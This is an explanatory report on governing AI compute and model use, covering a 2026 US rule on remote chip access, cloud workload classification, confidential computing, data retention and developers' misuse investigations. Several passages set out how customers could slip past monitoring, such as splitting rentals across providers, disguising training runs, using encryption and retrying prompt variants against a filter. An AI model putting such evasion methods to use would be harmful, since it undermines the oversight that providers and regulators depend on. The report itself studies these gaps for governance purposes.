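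According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the change narrows the old position on cloud services but does not overturn it. A data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company seems to remain outside the rule, because its chips are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such a data centre.

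The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre in, say, Thailand begins providing significant computing power to a Chinese company two years after buying its chips, its owner or operator must get a license. This puts the duty on the party most likely to know who the customers are, since the chip maker may have sold the equipment before the data centre had any tenants. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions.

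BIS also imposed a separate license requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The license requirement gives officials a chance to ask a Malaysian neocloud about its tenants before the chips arrive.

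The rule is "interim final", so Commerce could put it into force before hearing from the public (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that, to the fellow's knowledge, BIS had never before issued a rule it had not written.

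### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Computing power becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Dividing the H100's TPP by 16 gives its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training AI models: about 990 trillion operations a second. A customer that rents 760 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) and uses them at 40% of their peak speed gets:

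760 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is enough computing to train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A tenant with 760 H800s could supply that many chip-hours in about five months. The largest models of 2026 use far more computing, so a developer kept under the limit would be well behind the frontier unless it had other chips.

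The number of chips needed to reach the limit also falls as chips improve. NVIDIA's B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them reach it. By that measure, Indosat's chips for INF Tech would total about seven times the limit.

The threshold applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once, which is simple to check, but it ignores how long the customer uses it. A Chinese tenant with 700 H100s stays under the limit, yet if it keeps them for a year at the same 40%, it gets almost 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly four times as many as the tenant with 760 chips for 90 days. A limit on total operations would account for duration, but a provider would have to meter usage over the whole contract.

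It is also unclear whose use a provider should add together. BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" with its headquarters or parent in a listed country, whereas *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the limit in terms of "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s in one building, each is well under the limit, but their combined use exceeds it. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

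### A customer spread over several providers

The rule adds up the computing power in linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing a customer's chips between two of its own sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that a network joins closely enough to run as one, sharing machines, work and copies of data. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether these count as one, and whether to keep customers from listed countries on separate equipment.

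Unconnected providers would not see how much computing power a customer rents in total unless the customer told them. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 700 H100s from each of four companies, in Japan, Norway, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. It has 2,800 chips and about 44 million TPP, almost four times the limit. Each provider can run a perfect KYC check, identify the laboratory's Chinese parent and correctly conclude that it needs no license.

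Splitting the order makes it harder to train one large model, because the chips exchange data constantly and the links between continents are far slower than the cables inside a building. The laboratory would have to use training methods that exchange data less often, or give each site its own job. Many jobs divide easily, such as testing different designs, producing training data, or answering users' requests with a finished model. If the laboratory did join the four sites over the internet with its own software, each provider might see encrypted traffic leaving the building without knowing that another provider's chips were at the other end. It would be hard to show that any of them knew the sites were linked.

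Some bank customers similarly try to avoid a report by dividing a large sum of cash into smaller deposits. US law makes this splitting a crime, and banks file their reports with a central agency that can compare them. No such agency collects account records from the world's cloud providers. Egan and Heim's scheme would give a government reports to compare, but only about customers that crossed the threshold with a single provider. Catching the laboratory would require a much lower reporting threshold, perhaps 100 chips, and a shared way to identify the ultimate parent company when each account is in a different subsidiary's name.

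Even so, the limit would make it awkward to rent at the scale Chinese companies reportedly do now. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s from the cloud, which would increase its advanced computing power by about 60%. That is roughly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. Renting that much in lots just under the limit would take about 880 of them. A determined laboratory could arrange four, but hundreds would be hard to arrange without someone noticing.

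### Whether providers can comply

Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers have a good argument that large customers are already well documented. At $2.50 a chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $1.4 million a month. Customers of that size negotiate with sales staff and often pass a credit check, so the provider already has much of the paperwork. Microsoft proposed KYC duties for operators of large AI data centres in 2023. The proposal made commercial sense for Microsoft, which has a compliance department that most of its smaller rivals lack. The cost to those rivals is a separate question.

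Law firms describe the work of checking customers as substantial but familiar. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) puts data centres "on the front lines of national security laws" and expects them to concentrate their checks where the risk is highest. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*, Wise (2026) anticipated that the Act would bring stricter customer verification and records of individual transactions. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies consider screening logins by location, controlling who can use each account and keeping audit logs. These measures would help a provider notice that a customer in Singapore has all its engineers in Shenzhen, unless the engineers hide their location.

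The harder legal question is whether some operators broke the law before the rule. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS, in explaining the rule, made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, which already required a license for chips supplied *for* companies with Chinese parents. If BIS thinks an operator that built a data centre around one Chinese tenant bought the chips for that tenant, some operators may have broken the law while relying on the cloud opinions. Such an operator has to consider what it would be admitting if it applied for a license by February.

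American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the Remote Access Security Act would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment, but argues that it would also limit AI development in the United States. The November rule partly addresses this objection by exempting smaller users, though a high threshold also makes it easier for customers to split their usage to stay below it. Providers outside the United States could also object that buying certain chips obliges them to investigate their customers under American law. BIS's main sanction against these providers is to cut off future chips, which would badly hurt a growing neocloud but matter much less to one that already had all the chips it needed.

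The rule does not require a license for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. An identity check cannot establish whether a customer's use falls under this exemption. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models, and it could do both on the same rented chips. A provider that knew its customer was ByteDance would still have to work out whether the chips were running a recommender system or training a language model.

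## Can a cloud provider tell what its customers are computing?

A cloud provider can often tell, without opening a customer's files, whether the customer is training an AI model or running a finished one, but it can rarely tell what the model is for. Telling training from running is called workload classification, where a workload is any piece of computing work, such as one training run.

### Signals a provider already has

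Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of several others to find out what providers record, for *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They found that all providers keep billing records and commonly monitor power and network use to keep their clusters running properly. Some also collect readings from inside each server, such as how busy the chips' cores are. Providers don't normally look at code, data or model settings.

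| Signal | Why the provider has it | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The customer orders them | Thousands of chips with fast links suggest large-scale training |
| Duration | Billing by the second, hour or month | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Traffic between chips and servers | Network maintenance | Which machines are working on the same job |
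| Power draw | Power and cooling management | How hard the chips work, and in what rhythm |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Metering, sometimes billing | Many small exchanges suggest people using a finished model |
| Storage flows | Storage billing and logs | Steady reading of a large dataset and regular saving of large files suggest training |

Each signal is weak evidence on its own. A customer that rents 2,000 chips for three months might train one large model, train 40 small ones, or leave half the chips idle. If the chips also exchange data constantly, draw steady power, save a huge file every hour, and exchange little data with the internet, one large training run is by far the most likely explanation.

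### Why training looks different from serving

Training repeats a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each of the model's weights contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, they adjust the weights. When thousands of chips train one model together, each does part of the work and must exchange results with others before the next cycle can begin, so the whole cluster works in sync, often for weeks.

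A company that serves a model to users needs only the forward pass, which engineers call inference. The load tends to rise and fall over the day as users send more or fewer requests. One chip or a small group can handle each request, and the text of requests and replies travels over the internet.

Training on a given amount of text also uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training came within about 3% of the equipment's maximum power, because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21% spare.

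### Where the difference blurs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts. The model first generates many answers, which is ordinary inference. A program or another model scores them, and the chips then run a training step. Generating the answers can take most of the computing.

A provider would then see many chips that seem to be serving users but send little text to the internet. Fresh copies of the weights would also arrive every so often from a neighbouring group of chips. The small amount of outgoing text is an unreliable clue, because a law firm that runs a model over a million old contracts also sends little to the internet.

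Heim and colleagues classed reinforcement learning as "enhancement", a stage that follows the main training run and uses less data. They considered the main run the practical stage to monitor. Developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so a provider that looks only for the pattern of a main training run would miss a growing part of model development.

When training is spread over several sites, each site's provider could still recognise it, because the chips go through the full training cycle, but could not tell the size of the whole run. With newer methods, the sites also need to exchange results only occasionally. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised their sites only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), and a big transfer at that interval could pass for a backup.

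Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that recent methods have made large training runs on scattered hardware more feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large runs could become hard to detect within a decade if the methods keep improving. But the models it cites as trained across continents had at most 10 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards.

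### Giving providers a formal role

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that governments use cloud providers to help enforce rules on AI development. A provider would have four roles:

- As a securer, it would protect models and data from theft.
- As a record keeper, it would store who used how much computing, so that investigators could trace a harmful model back to its developer.
- As a verifier, it would check that customers' reports to regulators match what their machines did.
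- As an enforcer, it would limit or cut off customers that break the rules.

The verifier's job depends on classifying workloads. Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which a provider first lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a leading model. It runs sample workloads on them and records the signals each workload produces, then uses these records to set thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer rents such a set-up, the provider runs know-your-customer checks, asks what the machines are for and compares the answer with the classifier's result. It investigates if the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

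A cloud provider can more easily tell what a customer is computing if it asks them. It then only has to check whether the power trace fits the customer's answer, instead of choosing among every possible explanation of the trace. Lying is also a risk for the customer, because the provider can keep the answer and compare it with its records.

The scheme is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company or have close financial ties, as several leading ones do. Both then profit from fast AI development. Heim and colleagues warn of collusion on false reports and suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection in these cases.

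Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, does not rely on a provider's judgement. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from the AI company DeepMind. Under this scheme, inspectors could check whether a chip took part in a forbidden training run even months later. It has three parts:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also keeps a short digital fingerprint of the copy, which would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
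2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors test whether that transcript would really have produced the weights that match the fingerprint.
3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a rule sets its limit at the computing that trained PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, and a company with 100,000 H100-class chips trains a model with twice that much. The half beyond the limit takes about 29,600 chip-days, so a company that finishes it in 30 days needs about 990 chips, or 1% of its stock. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is about 95%. An inspector who picks a chip at random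 therefore has a probability *q* of finding evidence:

*q* = 0.0099 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0094

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors must examine *s* chips, where:

*s* = log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.0094) ≈ 244

That is about 3,000 inspections a year, or 3% of the stock. Larger runs use more chips and so need fewer inspections.

Shavit lists open technical problems that the plan depends on solving. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The built-in software also can't easily tell training from unrelated work such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from the scheme until someone solves that problem. In a rented cluster, the provider owns the chips but the customer holds the transcript, so neither could satisfy an inspector alone.

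### What the experiments found

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. Computer scientists had worked on a related problem for years, mainly to run data centres more efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published a labelled set of jobs and invited others to classify them. Two later studies directly tested whether training could be identified. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a chip.

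| Test | Data | Classes | Accuracy | Were the users cooperative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2022 | 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster, with about 60 seconds of chip readings from each | 26 designs of neural network | Up to 93% | Yes: the researchers ran every job |
| Rahman and Tajdari, 2026 | 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, with nine readings taken once a second | Training or not training | 98.2% | Partly: the researchers ran every job and disguised some |
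| Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026 | 930 recordings of five seconds each from one H200 | Training, inference or non-AI | 97% | Yes: the researchers ran every job |

All the jobs in the MIT set involved deep neural networks, so the challenge was to tell which design was running, not whether a customer was training at all. The best result came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its accuracy was lower, at 82% to 83%, when it had data from only the first minute of a job. The researchers suggested that this was because jobs look alike while they load their data.

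A provider could use Rahman and Tajdari's method at little expense, because chips already supply the readings it needs, such as power, temperature and memory use, and collecting them does not slow the customer's work. The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, with more than 99% accuracy every time the researchers trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth. They report that WAVE, another 2026 system, identifies families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but makes the workloads run at least 13 times slower, because it relies on a debugging tool.

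Gargiulo and Kulp measured an H200's power draw with a probe clamped around its power cable, so they needed no software on the server and no help from its user. Training was recognizable by a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, which spends much of its time waiting for memory. The probe took ten million readings a second, but their classifier did almost as well with 1/256 of them, so a simpler sensor might be enough.

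These are good results for small experiments. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted under three minutes on average and used at most eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip. A provider monitoring thousands of chips for weeks would have much more evidence, including the traffic between servers, which should make large training runs easier to recognise. But its customers would run a far wider mix of software than any researcher has tried. Neither team's ordinary training runs included reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to look like serving. The signals also change as developers adopt new methods and chips, so a provider would have to keep retraining its classifier.

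Customers who want to hide a training run can make it harder to recognise, usually at some cost in speed.

### What confidential computing hides

Customers who don't want to rely on a provider's promise not to look can use confidential computing, which is hardware encryption that hides their data and code from the provider. The customer's virtual machine runs in encrypted memory, and the provider never holds the keys. Before sending any data, the customer can use attestation to check that the machine is genuine and running the expected software.

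NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for AI chips with the H100 generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypted data travelling between the processor and the chip, but not the chip's own memory or the direct links between chips. The next generation protects both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight of the newer B200 chips. Serving models was about 1% to 3% slower with the right configuration, and training was 10% to 13% slower, which would deter few customers with sensitive work.

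A provider loses the most detailed signals. This mode disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing individual operations and restricts the chip's fine-grained timers, because both could leak what is in the protected memory. The provider may also lose easy access to readings such as chip utilisation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the customer's virtual machine takes control of the chip, so the provider would have to get the readings through the server's separate management controller or ask the customer for them.

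When a customer uses encryption, a provider can still see most of the signals it uses for billing and maintenance. It knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It also knows how much data goes to storage and the internet, and when, because encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing. Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption didn't raise the chips' energy use, so a provider can still measure power draw, and a probe on the cable should still pick up much of the rhythm of training. The provider might need a new classifier, since the encryption adds short delays in which the chip sits idle.

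The same technology could also let a provider learn more, if the customer agrees. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use attestation to prove that it ran a particular safety test, or did not train on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Power and traffic measurements cannot show this, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers using signed certificates of this kind alongside network taps and power sensors, so that each can be checked against the others. One obstacle is that outsiders cannot easily examine the system that would produce the proofs. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's version works from patents, intercepted messages and the parts of the code NVIDIA has published. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues,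 2026) explores measurements based on a chip's timing and memory behaviour, which would not need the manufacturer's software.

### The same computation for different purposes

Suppose two companies rent chips to train face-recognition models, one for unlocking phones and the other for a police force. Each trains its model to turn a photograph into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. They could use the same model design, the same kind of chips and even the same public collection of photographs. Their power draw, network traffic and storage flows would then match.

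Face unlock on a phone and a police face-recognition system differ only once they are in use. The phone compares a face with its owner's, while the police system may compare it with millions of stored faces. If the police system ran in the cloud, the provider might notice that every request searched a large database, but a photo service that groups holiday pictures by person also searches a large database of faces.

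Shavit made the same point about AI training in general, writing that training a model to benefit society takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors could learn something about purpose, such as whether the training text contained code for attacking computers, because the transcripts cover the data. Heim and colleagues say a provider cannot verify such details without looking at the customer's code or data, and they rule out giving providers that access.

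Ordinary business records are usually better evidence of a customer's purpose than telemetry is. An account may belong to an interior ministry, or a sales contract may describe the project. Some bills also show the use, since a customer that pays for speech transcription is transcribing speech. Microsoft's 2025 review of Israeli military use relied on such records, not on telemetry. A customer that rents bare chips and brings its own software leaves much less of this evidence.

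Current classifiers sometimes can't identify even the type of computation. The November 2026 rule on remote access exempts commercial recommender systems, but none of the three experiments had a class for them. To check whether a customer qualified, a provider would have to record its own examples of recommender systems, and it still couldn't tell from them whether the customer's system was commercial.

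### How many alarms would be right?

An alarm is less reliable when the activity it detects is rare. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 62% of the runs were training, and about 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct. If 1% of a provider's jobs were training, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

Customers whose use of computing would worry a regulator are probably rarer still. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A provider has 50,000 customers, of whom 50 are of concern. Its system detects 90% of those 50, but also raises a false alarm for 2% of everyone else:

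- Correct alarms: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- False alarms: 49,950 × 0.02 = 999
- Share of alarms that are correct: 45 ÷ 1,044 ≈ 4%

The provider would investigate about 22 innocent customers for each one of concern. If each case took one working day, the 1,044 cases would occupy four or five people for a year. They would spend most of that time asking innocent customers to explain themselves, and some of those customers would move to a competitor.

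Now suppose the provider checks only its 400 largest customers, 20 of whom are of concern. The system correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags about 8 others, so about 70% of its alarms are right. The system's accuracy hasn't changed, but 5% of the customers it checks are now of concern, compared with 0.1% before. A provider can review 26 cases carefully, and it probably has sales managers who know these large customers.

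The drawback is that the provider no longer checks the other 30 customers of concern, because they are small. That is reasonable for a rule about training the largest models, which takes many chips, but it works badly for many human rights abuses. A police force that searches for faces with an already trained model may need only a handful of chips, and its bill would look like a small business's.

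The 90% detection rate is also generous. The experiments approached or exceeded it when distinguishing training from other work, but a customer is usually of concern because of who it is or what it wants to do. No experiment has shown that power draw or network traffic can reveal either.

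## Can a model developer see how its models are used?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can read customers' requests, so it can learn more about their purposes than a chip maker or cloud provider can. Power readings don't show whether a face-recognition model will serve a phone maker or a police force, but a request to summarise a dissident's movements leaves little doubt about the customer's purpose. The developer loses this information if it lets another company run the model, promises not to store the text, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

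### Six ways to supply a model

People use a hosted model through a chat product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. The table compares these with four other routes. The retention periods come from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and from OpenAI's developer documentation.

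| Route | What the developer can record | Who holds the text | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat product | Account details, conversations, uploaded files | Developer | At Anthropic, up to 5 years if a consumer allows training; business chats until the customer deletes them, plus up to 30 days |
| Direct API | Account, billing, prompts, replies, results of safety checks | Developer | Normally up to 30 days at Anthropic and OpenAI |
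| Zero-data-retention contract | Account, billing, results of safety checks | Nobody, once the reply has gone out | At Anthropic, up to 2 years for text that safety systems flag |
| Another company's cloud | Depends on which company operates the service | Amazon on its Bedrock service; Google or Anthropic on Google Cloud | 30 days for Anthropic's newest models; otherwise mostly the operator's terms |
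| Customer's or government's own network | Whatever the customer agrees to report | Customer | Customer decides |
| Openly released weights | Nothing about use | Whoever runs the model, if anyone keeps it | That party decides |

Anthropic's two documents differ on how long it keeps conversations from its direct API. According to one, it deletes prompts and replies within 30 days. According to the other, it doesn't keep conversations by default, except with its newest models. Either way, for something an API customer did three months ago, Anthropic will usually have billing records but not the text.

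An API customer may be an app with thousands of users, in which case the developer sees what those users write but not their names. The account name can also mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

When a cloud provider resells a developer's model, the model is the same, but the provider may hold the usage records instead of the developer. On Bedrock, Amazon processes the data and keeps any text within its own cloud. Google sells one version of Claude that it manages and another that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic handles the data only in the second.

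Once people have downloaded a publicly released model, its developer may learn how they use it only by accident. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider operation ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. The developers of those models probably had no record of this use.

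### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, the developer doesn't store a prompt or its reply once it has sent the reply. Firms with confidential records want this because a developer can't leak or hand over text it no longer has. The developer can still learn something about how its models are used, because its classifiers (programs that label text as, say, fraud or malware) check each request as it arrives. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even under ZDR.

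ZDR mainly prevents a developer from comparing requests over time. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. If a filter stops 99.5% of them and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is:

1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup> ≈ 92%

The stored classifier results might reveal that attack anyway, because they would show a burst of blocked requests. Logs matter more when no single request looks harmful. For example, a spy might ask for help with a login page in one session and with translating an email in another.

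Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required that text from the use of its most capable models be stored for 30 days, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform, and automated systems review the stored text. Staff can read it only through a controlled process, for example after a classifier flags it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has not explained why it needs 30 days in particular.

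Both companies have since looked for a compromise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. The text of those interactions stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Anthropic is phasing in a scheme from autumn 2026 that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud. Nobody at Anthropic reads the logs, and the customer's security staff deal with the alerts. In the meantime, some customers can use the Fable models under ZDR for internal work.

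Anthropic's scheme suits a bank worried about a rogue employee. It would work badly if the customer were an interior ministry misusing the model as a matter of policy, because the ministry's own staff would receive the alerts. OpenAI would at least receive a signal. But most alarms about rare behaviour are false, and OpenAI could not read the text to check.

### How developers find misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information. Investigators then read the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts.

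Linking accounts matters because a banned user can open another one. Anthropic uses metadata, such as signs that accounts share a proxy service (a relay that hides where a user is), to trace many accounts to one organisation. Its September 2026 report attributes the largest case to Alibaba, accusing the company of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. One pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. After Anthropic banned them, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 before it could stop the campaign.

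The same report shows that an account holder may not be the end user. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage of one person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could see the purpose of the request more clearly than the customer's identity, but only because Moonshot had forwarded the request to Claude.

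OpenAI's recent cases also began or grew through small pieces of text. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 articles that investigators sampled were copies of other people's work. The institute has disputed *Le Monde*'s reporting on the case, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

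In October, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators pitched articles under seven invented journalists' names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, the earliest from July 2025, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes evidence such as prompts in Russian and Persian and the use of virtual private networks to hide the users' location, but not what first drew OpenAI's attention. Both groups also used ChatGPT for internal reports. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence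 campaigns*, the Russian operators used it to update their bosses, which helped reveal campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

These reports cover only the misuse that the companies caught and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable, not the typical ones. Careless users are probably overrepresented. OpenAI, for example, found people in a Cambodian scam network who gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A growing list of cases could mean more abuse or better detection. The reports also omit the number of accounts investigators examined and cleared. The companies rely heavily on what users typed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not verify the scammers' figures for their victims and earnings.

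### Counting uses without reading conversations

Investigators read a few suspicious accounts closely. To learn what everyone else does, a developer needs totals, and it can compile them without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
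2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar lists, and groups them.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the rest for private details.
4. Analysts see the groups and their sizes.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million Claude conversations and found that web and mobile app development made up more than 10%. They also tested it on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

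Clio also helped to uncover a network of accounts that wrote spam aimed at search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. For such safety work, authorised staff can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts, so users' privacy depends on access rules rather than on the grouping.

Clio is meant to drop topics raised by too few people. This protects someone who asks about a rare illness in a named village, but it would also hide a five-person surveillance unit. Clio's public totals are therefore good evidence about common uses but almost no evidence that a rare use is absent.

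Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses Clio to match conversations to occupational tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified messages automatically, without anyone reading them, and found that more than 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. *Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, proposes a stricter version of Clio that uses differential privacy. This method adds a measured amount of random noise to limit how much including or removing one conversation can change the chance of any published result. At a common setting, that chance can change by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. The noise makes small groups harder to report accurately.

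All these methods need a model to process the conversations, so they can't count uses on a network that sends the developer nothing.

### Claude in the Maven targeting system

Maven is a Pentagon system that runs on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. It combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets, and in 2026 it reportedly ran Claude. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work through Palantir since late 2024, on Amazon servers approved for secret data. Anthropic could not look up what officers asked Claude on those servers, although it could look up what users of its chat product asked.

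On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

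If Amodei didn't know about the strike, he could only have said this by relying on the Pentagon's description of its procedures. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers work in parallel and may have approved many targets before the war, so the pace doesn't prove that they hurried. But a rule that only requires a human to decide would also permit a very quick decision.

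Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon, which could check the records, had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir's statement could be true even if Claude was involved, because a model that accurately summarised an out-of-date file would have worked as designed.

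Before the war, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Court-released emails between Amodei and undersecretary Emil Michael show that they were fighting over guardrails, not access, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic*. Neither limit would have let Anthropic find out what happened in Minab, because banning a use does not give the supplier a right to information.

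A contract could have required the Pentagon to keep Claude's logs for a fixed period and to let Anthropic employees with security clearances read them after a serious incident. It could also have let Anthropic run its own classifiers inside the network. OpenAI took a similar approach in the Pentagon agreement it announced at the end of February. Under that agreement, its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved.

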